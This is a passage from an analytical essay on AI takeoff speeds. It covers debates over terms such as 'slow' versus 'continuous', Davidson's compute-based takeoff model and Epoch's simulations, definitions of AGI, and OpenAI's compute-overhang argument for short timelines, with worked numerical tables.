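By 2020, some writers had switched from "fast" and "slow" to "continuous" and "discontinuous", because "slow" seemed a poor name for what Christiano expected. In 2022, *For every choice of AGI difficulty* proposed "gradual" and "sudden" so that readers would not confuse takeoff with timelines. It also suggested the term takeoff "dynamics" instead of "speeds".

The new words were better, but the post kept Christiano's test, in which output has to double over four years before it doubles within one. It also offered a version that used AI capabilities instead of output. Both versions still depend on how many years a doubling takes. If some measure of AI ability has doubled every six months since records began, its first one-year doubling comes before any four-year period is complete, so that progress would count as sudden under the test even though it has been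 steady.

A 2023 post about OpenAI's preference for an early AGI used the phrase "slow, continuous takeoff", and a reader objected that "continuous" was clear enough and "slow" was confusing. A co-author replied that speed, measured in time, and smoothness, measured in capabilities, were separate dimensions, and that a smooth takeoff could be very short. The reader, who had taken "short timelines" to mean a fast takeoff, withdrew the objection and distinguished three things: how long until takeoff is over, how long takeoff itself lasts, and how smooth it is.

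In 2023, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued that a continuous takeoff can still be fast. He compared it to the face of Everest, which is steep even though no spot on it is much higher or lower than another spot a millimetre away. He was correcting his own earlier use of "slow takeoff" for Davidson's forecast of a takeoff from 20% to 100% of tasks in about three years.

People were still using the term "slow takeoff" in 2024, when Raemon's *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* asked them to stop. Raemon warned that policymakers would predictably take it to mean "long timelines". Raemon preferred "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", and thought "continuous" and "discontinuous" had too many syllables to catch on. One reader replied that "fast" naturally describes how steep a curve is, and suggested "rapid" or "gradual" for takeoff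 and "soon" or "late" for when it begins. Like "slow" and "fast", "rapid" and "gradual" mix speed with continuity, because a takeoff can be both rapid and gradual. Another commenter's suggestion avoids this by naming the unit of time, as in "months-long takeoff" or "years-long takeoff".

In a reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, Christiano later raised his probability of a takeoff that was fast by his own economic test from 30% to between 40% and 50%. But he put nearly all of that probability on cases close to the boundary between fast and slow, and gave less than 10% to the kind of abrupt jump that Yudkowsky's side had described. He also thought it fairly likely that takeoff would be fast by some reasonable measures of output and slow by others, depending mainly on how AI's work on AI research is valued.

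### Why a "slow" takeoff can arrive first

The earlier example with 100 units of research shows how the "slow" curve in Alexander's graphs can be higher than the "fast" one at every point. People complete 10 units a year, and in the gradual world AI doubles the pace after unit 40. Suppose AI in that world first becomes very useful at unit 40, is halfway to AGI in ability at unit 70, and reaches AGI at unit 100. In the sudden world, no AI is very useful until unit 100.

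| Level of ability | Gradual world | Sudden world | Gradual world's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First very useful AI | year 4 | year 10 | 6 years |
| Halfway to AGI | year 5.5 | year 10 | 4.5 years |
| AGI | year 7 | year 10 | 3 years |

The gradual world reaches every level first because its three-year takeoff ends before the sudden world's instantaneous one happens.

"Faster" is therefore as ambiguous as "slow". Raemon originally understood a slow takeoff as one that takes more calendar time, and then described this as what people now call long timelines. But how long a takeoff lasts is different from when it ends. The gradual takeoff in the example lasts longer but ends sooner, so Raemon's "maybe even faster takeoff" is correct only if "faster" refers to the arrival date.

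The "slow" curve doesn't have to stay ahead, either. In a footnote, Alexander wondered whether his result just reflected where he had drawn the sudden jump. He answered that if a jump exists somewhere along the path of AI progress, people will reach it sooner with help from AI than without. That is true if the jump is in the same place in both worlds, but it doesn't establish where the jump is.

A hardware overhang could also let the world that reaches AGI later reach superintelligence first. In the example, the sudden world has had three more years to build chips by the time AGI arrives. If it then needs only one year to reach superintelligence, while the gradual world needs five, it gets there in year 11 and the gradual world in year 12.

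### One history, two definitions of AGI

A weaker definition of AGI shortens the timeline and lengthens takeoff by the same amount. Alice expects an AI in 2027 that can do most office tasks but can't manage a long project by itself. She expects AI that matches professionals at practically all cognitive tasks in 2030, and superintelligence in 2032. Her takeoff lasts five years if she calls the 2027 system AGI, and two if she applies the term only to the 2030 system. If a hundred people agreed with Alice about all three dates but disagreed about which of the two systems to call AGI, their answers would still show a perfect correlation between short timelines and slow takeoff.

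The choice of definition can even reverse a real pattern. Bob expects the same three systems in 2031, 2036 and 2039.

| Forecaster | What counts as AGI | Date of AGI | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | AI that does most office tasks | 2027 | 5 years |
| Alice | AI that matches professionals | 2030 | 2 years |
| Bob | AI that does most office tasks | 2031 | 8 years |
| Bob | AI that matches professionals | 2036 | 3 years |

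If Alice and Bob use the same definition of AGI, Alice has the shorter timeline and the faster takeoff under either definition. But if Alice means the office system and Bob means the professional one, Alice expects AGI in 2027 with a five-year takeoff and Bob expects it in 2036 with a three-year takeoff, so short timelines seem to go with slow takeoff.

In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expresses suspicion of milder definitions of AGI and suggests that many people who aren't worried about existential risk combine very short timelines to AGI with very long timelines to AI transforming the world. Such a person could have gone from saying that AGI was fifty years away to saying that it is nearly here but will take fifty years to change much, while moving their date for the transformation by at most a few years.

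She proposes holding the starting point constant and asking about physical technology. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft. How many years of progress, at the old human pace, would those fields then make in each calendar year?

- On the fast view, AI improves its own software for some months while physical technology hardly changes. The resulting superintelligence then needs only days, weeks or months to create technologies that would have taken people centuries.
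- On the slow view, AI can't speed up its own progress that much until it also automates the physical work behind it, such as making chips. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years, but signs of this appear in physical technology before 2028.
- Sceptics expect AI to speed up research modestly, or just to keep it from slowing down.

The three views share a timeline, so the definition of AGI can't explain why they differ. Cotra holds the date fixed only to compare them. She expects short timelines to go with fast takeoff if everyone uses the same milestone, but thinks loose definitions tend to link short timelines with slower takeoff.

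Different definitions of AGI already give widely different arrival dates. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner pointed out in 2026 that serious people had announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it a decade or more away. She argues that the differences between definitions mattered little when AI was far from meeting any of them, but matter now because AI is very good at some things and poor at others, so it can meet one definition years before another. If AI meets two definitions ten years apart, choosing between them can add ten years to an estimate of how long takeoff lasts. Toner recommends naming a specific milestone, such as fully automated AI research, instead of AGI.

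Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes a much stricter milestone, a population of AIs that could keep maintaining and copying itself if every human died. The AIs would have to use robots to run power stations, mines and chip factories. She thinks this might happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. The milestone is hard to redefine as something easier, but it is an awkward point from which to measure takeoff because it depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. Superintelligent software could exist before the robots do, in which case takeoff measured from self-sufficiency to superintelligence would have a negative length.

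### How to make the claim testable

A few steps turn "short timelines mean slow takeoff" into a claim that evidence could count against.

1. Choose two events that an outsider could recognise, one for the start of takeoff and one for the end, and use them for everyone.
2. Give the length of takeoff in months or years. If the claim is really about jumps, ask instead what the best AI could do a year before the final event.
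3. Decide whether the claim is about what an earlier date would cause or about what it would tell us. A causal claim also has to say what makes AGI earlier and what stays the same.
4. Say which result would count against the claim, then check whether the answer survives a different choice of starting event.

A survey of forecasters could test the evidential version of the claim. It might ask when an AI company will first be able to do all its research without people, and how many months will then pass before AI is far better than top experts at nearly everything. If the claim holds among them, those who give earlier dates will also give longer gaps.

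The survey has to ask for the gap directly. Asking for two dates and subtracting them builds in a correlation, because guessing too early a date for the first event also makes the gap longer. Suppose the two dates were unrelated and varied equally from person to person. Ignoring the requirement that superintelligence come second, the correlation between the first date and the gap would be −1/√2, or about −0.71. This would wrongly look like strong evidence that short timelines go with slow takeoff.

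The causal version of the claim predicts a shorter gap if a shortage of researchers delays the first event by three years while factories keep making chips at the same rate and AGI needs the same amount of research. Nobody can test this directly, but a modeler can change the date and hold everything else fixed.

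## A model that gives both answers, 2023

In Davidson's model, the user can change how hard AGI is to build, or how much harder it is than the useful AI that comes before it, and see what happens to the date of AGI and the length of takeoff. Takeoff here lasts from when AI could automate a fifth of cognitive tasks until it could automate them all. If AGI is easier to build, it arrives sooner and takeoff is shorter. If AGI is just as hard to build but the gap in difficulty is smaller, takeoff is also shorter, but AGI arrives later.

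### The distance from useful AI to AGI

Davidson's median estimate is that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The largest training run he mentions had used about 3 × 10²⁴, which left a gap of more than eleven orders of magnitude, though better algorithms could close part of it. He took his range of values from Cotra's earlier model and added one order of magnitude because AGI is a higher bar than the milestone she forecast.

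Weaker AI takes less compute to train. The effective FLOP gap is Davidson's name for the difference in effective compute between training AI that can readily perform 20% of tasks and training AGI. His best guess is four OOMs, so if AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP, the weaker AI takes 10³². But he finds anything from one to eight OOMs plausible, because the evidence is weak and conflicting:

- The language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might take AI across the gap, which would make it about five OOMs.
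- People with 10% bigger brains score about five IQ points higher. If that relationship held much further, a brain ten times bigger would add about 120 points, which seems enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger might take 100 times as much compute to train, so this suggests two OOMs.
- AI might learn the first 20% of tasks from examples that take seconds, but need examples that take months to learn the rest. The gap would then be more than five OOMs.
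- Reorganising a job so that AI can do a fifth of it is a lot of work. AI that is good enough to be worth the trouble may be nearly good enough to do the whole job, which would make the gap smaller.

The comparison with brains treats intelligence as a single quantity. AI can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so it might automate a fifth of the economy long before it could do the rest. Davidson therefore doubts the gap is much below two orders of magnitude.

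### From eight years to five

Davidson first leaves out any help from AI and adds up the growth in software efficiency, calculations per dollar and spending. He expects software efficiency to double every 2.2 years once investors take AI seriously, and calculations per dollar and world spending on AI chips each to double about every three years. In OOMs per year, that makes:

0.14 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.34

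Hardware should improve faster as research spending accumulates, and Davidson puts the total pace at about 0.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. The largest training run can also take a growing share of the world's chips for a while, which raises the pace to about 0.7. In his example, one of the four OOMs comes from this growing share. The other three take 3 / 0.4 = 7.5 years, which he rounds to eight, so the four OOMs average about half an OOM a year.

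Crossing a gap of two OOMs would take much less than half as long, because the growing share of chips would still supply one OOM and the other would take only 2.5 years.

The full model includes complications that this sum leaves out, such as the delay between designing a better chip and producing it. These raise the estimate from 8 years to 12. Adding help from AI then lowers it to 5.

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out the model's equations, including one each for what people, machines and AI together produce in goods and services, hardware research and software research. At each step of a simulation, the size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. AI's work on those tasks then raises economic output and speeds up both kinds of research, which makes the next training run larger. Investment grows faster once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, a point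 that Davidson calls "wake up".

If AI takes over a share *x* of tasks, people can concentrate on the others, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*). AI can also do far more of those tasks than people did, but the tasks that only people can do limit how much this helps. Under Davidson's best guess about that limit, AI can multiply output by at most 1/(1 − *x*)³.

| Share of tasks AI does | Smallest increase in output | Largest increase in output |
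|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25-fold | 2-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 75% | 4-fold | 64-fold |

The same formula applies to research, so AI speeds up its own development modestly at the start of takeoff and enormously near the end.

### Ten thousand simulated futures

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where anyone can change the model's inputs. Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, coded the model and ran it 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from Davidson's ranges.

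He excluded combinations of inputs that implied AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy, or 5% of AI research and hardware development, at the time of writing. This lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3 and the median takeoff from five years to about four. Some runs also make AI research easier to automate than other work, so AI is already speeding up research considerably when takeoff starts. This lowered the median takeoff to about three years.

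The table compares these simulations with a second set that uses a much lower median for AGI difficulty, and with Davidson's own estimates. The simulated figures leave out runs in which AGI doesn't arrive by 2100.

| Percentile | Takeoff in years, median difficulty 10³⁶ FLOP | Takeoff in years, median difficulty 10³¹ FLOP | Davidson's own estimate, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
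| 20th | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 6.1 | 20 |

Davidson's own range is wider than the model's because he adjusted for things the model leaves out. A sudden jump in ability could make takeoff very short, while gathering data and deploying AI could make it longer.

The results also vary between versions of the model. The *Description* gives medians of 3.6 years for takeoff and 2045 for AGI, while Davidson's summary gives 2.9 years and 2043.

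The forecast is close to the boundary between slow and fast by Christiano's economic test. Christiano expected each doubling of world output to take about half as long as the one before. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson's best guess is that a couple of doublings will each take only a third or a quarter as long as the one before, and that later ones will take slightly more than half as long. He counts takeoff as fast if a doubling takes a quarter as long as the one before or less, and as slow if it takes half as long or more.

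### Why an easier AGI takes off faster

When Davidson lowered the median difficulty from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median date of AGI moved from 2043 to 2034 and the median length of takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. The same change raises his own probability that takeoff will last less than a year from about 25% to 40%.

One reason is that the gap can't be larger than the distance left to AGI. Davidson thinks that even training runs 300 times larger than those of the time, or about 10²⁷ FLOP, would not produce AI that could readily perform 20% of tasks. If AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP, that leaves nine OOMs, enough for any gap in his range. If it takes 10³¹, only four are left, so the gap can't be six or eight OOMs. The other reason is that if AGI is easy to reach, developers would get there while their largest training runs still used a small share of the world's chips, so they could cross much of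 the gap just by using more chips.

The effect is weaker if takeoff is measured from the point when AI can automate 20% of the tasks in AI research and hardware development. By that measure, lowering the difficulty shortens the median takeoff only from 4.3 years to 3.7. The shortest fifth of takeoffs last up to 2.2 years in both sets of simulations. So even within one model, the link between early AGI and a fast takeoff depends partly on how the start of takeoff is defined.

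The relationship between timelines and takeoff speed could also reverse after AGI. If the difficulty is 10³⁶ FLOP, Davidson estimates that the world could run about ten trillion AGIs by the time someone trained the first one. If it is below 10²⁸, the world might not be able to run enough of them to speed up research much. This is Sandberg's argument that an early AGI takes off slowly because hardware is scarce. Davidson allows for this possibility, but still expects superintelligence within a year of AGI.

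### Why a shorter takeoff can mean a later AGI

If the difficulty of AGI stays the same, a narrower gap means that useful AI appears later, so it has less time to speed up research before AGI arrives. When Davidson narrowed the gap this way in the model, takeoff became two years shorter and AGI arrived three years later. This result quantifies Christiano's argument that gradual progress brings AGI sooner.

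A simpler calculation shows how a ratio of three to two can arise. Suppose effective compute grows by 0.4 OOMs a year until AI can automate 20% of tasks, and by one OOM a year after that. The second rate is 2.5 times the first, which is about how much AI's help speeds up takeoff in Davidson's simulations.

| | Distance to AGI | Gap | Years until takeoff starts | Length of takeoff | Years until AGI |
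|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard AGI, wide gap | 10 OOMs | 4 OOMs | 15 | 4 years | 19 |
| Hard AGI, narrow gap | 10 OOMs | 2 OOMs | 20 | 2 years | 22 |
| Easy AGI, narrow gap | 6 OOMs | 2 OOMs | 10 | 2 years | 12 |

If the gap for the hard AGI is narrower, developers have to cover two more orders of magnitude without much help from AI. That takes five years instead of two, so takeoff is two years shorter and AGI arrives three years later. The easy AGI has the same two-year takeoff as the hard AGI with a narrow gap, but it arrives ten years sooner because developers have fewer orders of magnitude to cover.

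Davidson also plots the simulated futures by date of AGI and length of takeoff. Early dates should go with short takeoffs in this plot, because differences in AGI difficulty should affect it most. At the table's 1.5 years of delay per OOM, narrowing the gap from eight OOMs to one would delay AGI by about ten years. The simulated dates vary far more than that, with a 10th percentile of 2030 and a 90th of 2100 or later, so most of the variation must come from something else. AGI difficulty is the obvious candidate, and Davidson also found it to be the most important input for takeoff speed, ahead of the gap. A very early AGI also can't follow a long takeoff, because no simulation starts with AI that can automate 20% of tasks.

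Davidson built part of this pattern into the inputs by making the simulations tend to combine an easy AGI with a small gap and fast growth in investment. He reasoned that an AGI that needs expensive training leaves more room for cheaper AI to be useful first, and that investment can grow faster from a low base. The plot mostly shows what follows from these beliefs, so it can't confirm them. Davidson also suspects that he made the correlations between inputs too strong, which would exaggerate the extreme outcomes.

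Neither result shows how a delay would affect takeoff. In both, the date changes because Davidson changed the difficulty of AGI or the size of the gap. A law that held up research for ten years would leave the difficulty and the gap the same, while chips and money might continue to accumulate.

### What the result depends on

The three-for-two trade assumes that nothing else changes along with the gap. A critic who examined the model in detail described a case where this assumption fails. If some tasks are hard to automate because AI doesn't fit easily into existing work, the gap is wider, but AI may also be unable to make up for a shortage of people on the remaining research tasks, so it speeds up research less. When the critic changed the inputs to reflect this and stopped the simulated developers from using extra computing time to make up for smaller training runs, takeoff was slower and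 AGI arrived later, even though AGI was no harder to train.

The critic also found a questionable assumption in the code. The size of the gap determines both how hard the easiest tasks are and how much harder the last 80% are than the first 20%. If AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP, widening the gap from four OOMs to six lowers the compute needed for 20% of tasks by two OOMs, but lowers the compute needed for 5% by 2.7. Investors therefore wake up to AI's potential earlier than they would from the wider gap alone. Davidson argues that tasks close together in difficulty above the 20% mark are probably close together below it too. That seems a reasonable guess, but it makes the exact ratio of three to two depend partly on how he spaced the tasks. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because it depends only on useful AI speeding up the remaining research.

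Both results also depend on Davidson's assumption that developers can reach AGI by improving and scaling up existing methods. If Byrnes is right that AGI needs a new kind of AI, training runs could cross the whole gap without producing AGI. A small team with a better method could also cross the gap suddenly. Davidson thinks there is only about a 6% chance of a jump near human level that equals more than ten years of earlier progress. Someone who thinks such a jump is likely will learn little from the model about timelines or takeoff.

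Outsiders have checked the model only in part. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer says they read the summaries, the evidence on the gap and the mathematical description in depth but skimmed the rest. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that nobody had systematically replicated the model or tried to break it. They add that its results depend mostly on very uncertain guesses about how far and how fast AI can automate research. Language models drafted most of the RAND report, and researchers directed, checked and revised the drafting. The report also describes takeoff in Davidson's model as starting at human-level AI, although his main measure ends there. But its criticism about replication is fair, since Epoch's simulations run the original model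 and don't test it against an independent one.

### The 2023 inputs against later estimates

Davidson chose a cautious figure for software progress. Most measurements he had seen showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years, but he assumed that progress towards AGI had been slower, with a doubling every two and a half years. He estimated that a less cautious figure would bring AGI forward by two to five years and make takeoff faster.

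Later estimates of growth in effective compute are much higher. By early 2025, Epoch estimated that algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year, while the physical compute in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by about 12 a year, up from about 2.5 in the original model. Twelvefold growth is 1.08 OOMs a year, so developers would cross a four-OOM gap in 3.7 years without any extra help from AI, compared with eight years in Davidson's simple calculation.

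Sarma and colleagues report that newer data moves the central estimate for AGI from about 2040 to about 2030. In the update they cite, the new growth rates alone moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Most of the remaining change came from assuming that the AI of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which implies that AGI would take only about 2 × 10³² FLOP. This requirement is close to the one for the easier AGI in Davidson's second set of simulations, so anyone who accepts it should expect AGI sooner and a faster takeoff. But 2.5% is a rough guess, and the update's author admits it is hard to support with data.

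Investment also seems to have surged earlier than Davidson expected. In the model, the surge starts when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, which would be worth about $3 trillion a year. Sarma and colleagues put spending on AI infrastructure by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion a year. But in late 2026, the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, an imperfect measure of what AI could do, was still less than a twentieth of that $3 trillion. An early surge in spending should bring AGI forward. It should also make takeoff longer, because developers will already have used up some of the room to expand their training runs. Davidson expected that room to shrink to one or two OOMs by 2030.

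## OpenAI's case for arriving early, 2023 to 2024

If an early surge in spending brings AGI forward and also lengthens takeoff, people who want a slow takeoff have a reason to hurry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came to a similar conclusion soon after the company released ChatGPT. In StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview (2023/01/19)* (2023), he described a two-by-two grid of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff. He said the safest world, and the one he thought was coming, had short timelines and a slow takeoff, but he didn't explain why the two should go together.

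In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that short timelines would probably lead to a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang", and that they seemed to make coordination easier. He measured takeoff from the first AGI to its more powerful successors. A slower takeoff, he argued, would give people more time to learn by experiment how to make AI safe, and to adapt to it. *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes the passage.

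Sandberg's 2010 argument for a softer early takeoff was about which beliefs are consistent with each other. Altman was running a company that could affect when AGI arrived, so his version depends on earlier AGI causing a slower takeoff.

### Giving up time before takeoff to gain time during it

In June 2023, Hadshar and Lintz tried to set out the strongest form of Altman's case. They didn't work at OpenAI, they filled many gaps in the argument themselves, and neither was fully convinced by it.

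They accept that a late AGI with a slow takeoff would be safer, because people would have more time before and during takeoff. But they claim that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely, partly because a small group of companies could more easily agree to slow down once their systems became dangerous. In 2023 only a handful of companies were at the frontier, all of them Western, and most took the risks of AI seriously. Training also needed so much compute that everyone could see who was doing it. Later there might be more companies, in more countries, with stronger commercial incentives and less caution.

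The other reason is that, according to Hadshar and Lintz, the compute overhang was plausibly smaller in 2023 than it would be later, since better chips, a rush of capital or the end of a moratorium on large training runs could suddenly make much more compute available. A leading company might therefore do better to use up the existing overhang, even if that brought AGI forward.

Arriving early is worthwhile only if time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. Hadshar and Lintz think it is, because safety researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, governments tend to regulate after a problem appears, and the public would learn to live with AI by using it. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2033 and superintelligence in 2034, but hurrying moves those dates to 2031 and 2033. This removes two years before takeoff and adds one during it, so it helps only if a year of takeoff is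 worth more than two earlier years.

Christiano has made the same kind of calculation. If hurrying loses a year now and gains half a year later, it is worthwhile only if the later time is more than twice as valuable. He thought the world would probably have been better off if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, because developers would have used up the easy gains sooner and further scaling would have been slower. But he also thought faster progress had begun to do more harm than good around the time of GPT-3, which came out in 2020. On his view, the case for hurrying no longer held by the time Altman made it.

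One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought that releasing ChatGPT had shortened timelines and intensified the race between companies, which made coordination harder. Another critic preferred the opposite corner of Altman's grid, long timelines with a fast takeoff. The critic argued that a long wait would give researchers time to solve the technical problems, while a slow takeoff would give competitors more time to push each other into deploying unsafe systems. Someone replied that a slow takeoff would also produce visible accidents, which could persuade governments and companies to be more careful.

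*Are short timelines actually bad?* tentatively agrees with Altman that short timelines and a slow takeoff are the safest combination, but that view doesn't commit anyone to speeding up AI progress. Its author would still slow progress if given the choice, but was less sure about stopping it for five years.

### What counts as an overhang

The phrase "less of a compute overhang" puzzled one participant on LessWrong. Developers in 2023 could still greatly increase their use of compute, so if AGI came very soon, it would come before they reached the limit. To the participant, that seemed to be exactly the case in which the overhang was large.

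Someone replied that Altman probably had a delay in mind. If everyone stopped working on AGI for ten years, computers would improve so much that AGI might then run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The puzzled participant accepted the logic but found the wording confusing. A ten-year timeline could mean ten years of work on a hard problem or ten years of no work followed by a quick success, and the two leave very different amounts of spare compute.

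Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips, AGI needs 100,000 of them, and the stock of chips grows to the equivalent of 320 million over the next ten years.

| When AGI arrives | Chips in the world | Chips the first AGI needs | Room to use more chips | Room to improve the software, if the best design needs 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 million | 100,000 | 100-fold | 100-fold |
| In ten years, because research stopped | 320 million | 100,000 | 3,200-fold | 100-fold |
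| In ten years, because AGI is harder | 320 million | 160 million | 2-fold | 160,000-fold |

If research stops, AGI will need as many chips as before while the stock of chips keeps growing, so the delay multiplies the room to use more chips by 32, and Altman is right. But if AGI takes ten years because it needs 1,600 times as many chips, developers will have almost no room left when they reach it. Altman's claim is wrong in that case, because an AGI built now would have 50 times as much room as one built in ten years.

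His argument therefore works for someone deciding when to build an AGI of a given difficulty, but not for a forecaster like the marathon spectator. The forecaster should infer that an early AGI was easy to build, and an easy AGI leaves developers with plenty of chips they haven't yet used.

The same participant later suggested that "overhang" could also mean algorithmic headroom, which is arguably closer to Bostrom's use of the term. The participant thought that shorter timelines clearly mean less overhang in this sense.

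The last column of the table is consistent with this, at least when AGI is late because it is hard. Developers who needed 160 million chips have far more waste to remove than developers who needed 100,000. But the column is calculated as if the best possible design needs 1,000 chips in every case. If AGI is harder because intelligence takes more computation, the best design might need 1.6 million chips, and the possible improvement would again be 100-fold. Researchers would also spend the ten years making algorithms more efficient, so they might find many of the improvements before AGI rather than after.

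Altman's claim is strongest if "overhang" means the hardware that accumulates during a delay, and it has some support if the word means inefficient software. If it means how much further developers can scale up, the claim is backwards for an AGI that arrives before spending has peaked. Altman was writing about the period after the first AGI, but that doesn't settle which meaning he intended, because all three affect how fast AI could improve then.

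### Seven trillion dollars for chips

In February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion to build AI chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely responded with *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*. He predicted that Altman wouldn't raise $7 trillion, but pointed out that even 1% would nearly double what the world had spent on chipmaking equipment the year before. More chips would bring AGI sooner and leave more compute for improving it once it arrived. Lovely asked whether Altman had changed his mind about overhangs.

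Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, was harsher. In remarks quoted in the comments on *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions*, he argued that nobody can try to multiply investment in hardware and also claim to be hurrying because a hardware overhang is dangerous. The table supports his argument. If AGI needs 100,000 chips and the world has 100 million instead of 10 million, AGI could expand its chip use 1,000-fold instead of 100-fold. Investment in hardware would then cause both short timelines and a fast takeoff.

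Altman's defenders replied that an overhang consists of idle chips, and that his chips would be used immediately. Developers would learn from each increase in scale before the next one. One commenter, who worked on AI chips, contrasted this with a world where investors ignore AI for 20 years while the cost of computing halves every two and a half years. Computing power that cost $7 trillion at the start would then cost $27 billion, and someone could advance AI very far in a single step. The commenter added that chips designed for one kind of neural network might not be able to run a very different superintelligence.

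This answers part of the objection, because steady use gives people more warning than a sudden discovery. But owners can still switch chips from serving customers to AGI. Byrnes, who expects AGI to need a new kind of algorithm, also doubted that the factories would make only specialised chips. He argued that their owners would make whatever was most profitable, and that the extra supply would lower the price of more flexible chips too. He thought the chip project should be compared with OpenAI not pursuing it, rather than with a world that had ignored AI.

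One commenter defended Altman's plan to build chip factories, but the commenter's figures supported the plan's critics. The commenter assumed that an AGI needs 20 chips at $25,000 each, so $900 billion a year of spending on AI chips would add 1.8 million AGIs a year. The commenter counted these as 2.94 million extra workers, after allowing for their longer working hours and for the chips that developers would use to train better models. With Altman's factories, the commenter supposed, an AGI would cost $120,000 and the world would produce $2.1 trillion worth of chips and supporting parts a year. On those assumptions, the factories would raise the number of extra workers to about 29 million a year, ten times as many as without them. The commenter got 572 million by forgetting that each AGI needs 20 chips. The commenter agreed that the plan would make takeoff faster, but not so fast that people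 couldn't respond.

Another reply extended the overhang argument to chip factories. If people don't build them now, an AGI could gain a great deal by building them later, so it would be safer to advance every technology at once. Byrnes answered with two thought experiments. If a century of technical and economic progress happened overnight, AGI would arrive tomorrow and takeoff would last a day. If everyone on Earth hibernated for 20 years and then carried on as before, AGI would arrive 20 years later and takeoff would be no faster. So bringing AGI forward doesn't always slow takeoff, and delaying it doesn't always speed takeoff up.

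Byrnes concluded that anyone who wants a slow takeoff should find the bottleneck and speed up everything else. Most people who expect AGI to come from existing methods think chips are at least a major part of the bottleneck. If they are right, Byrnes's advice implies that people who want a slow takeoff should avoid building more chips. The commenter who wanted to advance every technology admitted that they had perhaps got carried away.

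Some people defended Altman's consistency in other ways. One suggested that he wanted special chips to extend OpenAI's lead, which would give it more control at critical moments, but someone pointed out that he seemed to be proposing factories for the whole industry. Another thought he might believe that AGI's benefits to people alive today justify going faster. That would explain the chip plan without bad faith, but it is a different argument from the one about overhangs.

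### Whether anyone can choose a slow takeoff

A commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's post objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, not on companies' decisions. OpenAI can bring AGI forward somewhat by accelerating its own research, but it can't make takeoff slow. If software can improve itself explosively on existing chips, hurrying only shortens the time before that happens.

OpenAI also treats takeoff speed as only partly a matter of choice. In its 2023 essay, the company expects the final stages to go quickly even if the transition starts slowly, and says developers will probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. A critic who had commented on Altman's draft doubted that releasing weaker systems first would smooth out the sharp changes ahead. Altman left the sentence about a gradual transition unchanged.

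One reply accepted that nobody can choose the technology and treated the decision as a bet. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, takeoff is fast and safety is very hard, and hurrying lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1% to zero. In the other, overhangs matter and safety is merely tricky, and hurrying raises the chance from 5% to 50%. Hurrying gives an average chance of survival of 25%, compared with 3% for holding back.

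The result depends on the assumption that hurrying would barely lower the chance of survival in the first world. If safety there is hard but time helps a great deal, so that hurrying lowers that chance from 60% to 10%, holding back gives the better overall chance of survival, 32.5% compared with 30%. Someone who is unsure whether overhangs control takeoff therefore needs to estimate both how much hurrying would slow takeoff and how much the lost years would have improved the chance of survival.

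People may also have more influence over hardware than Altman's argument implies. Another commenter noted that Hadshar and Lintz seem to treat hardware growth as fixed, although chipmaking depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries. A few participants in that chain could slow production for everyone. AGI could then arrive later without a large stock of chips already built, and most of the reason to hurry would disappear.

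Many readers suspected that Altman had started from the conclusion. One participant on LessWrong wouldn't have been surprised if he was rationalising what he already wanted to do, and Scott Alexander opened his response, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, by imagining ExxonMobil releasing a fine statement on climate change. Another participant noted that OpenAI had reported delaying GPT-4's release to avoid speeding up the race, which suggested it wasn't simply pursuing short timelines. A self-serving motive wouldn't make the argument wrong, but the chip plan and the delay are conflicting evidence, so OpenAI's conduct gives little indication of how seriously it took the point about overhangs.

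### OpenAI's later statements

In October 2025, OpenAI added a notice to the essay warning that the information about the company's structure is out of date. The notice, which Longterm Wiki's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* reproduces, doesn't mention takeoff.

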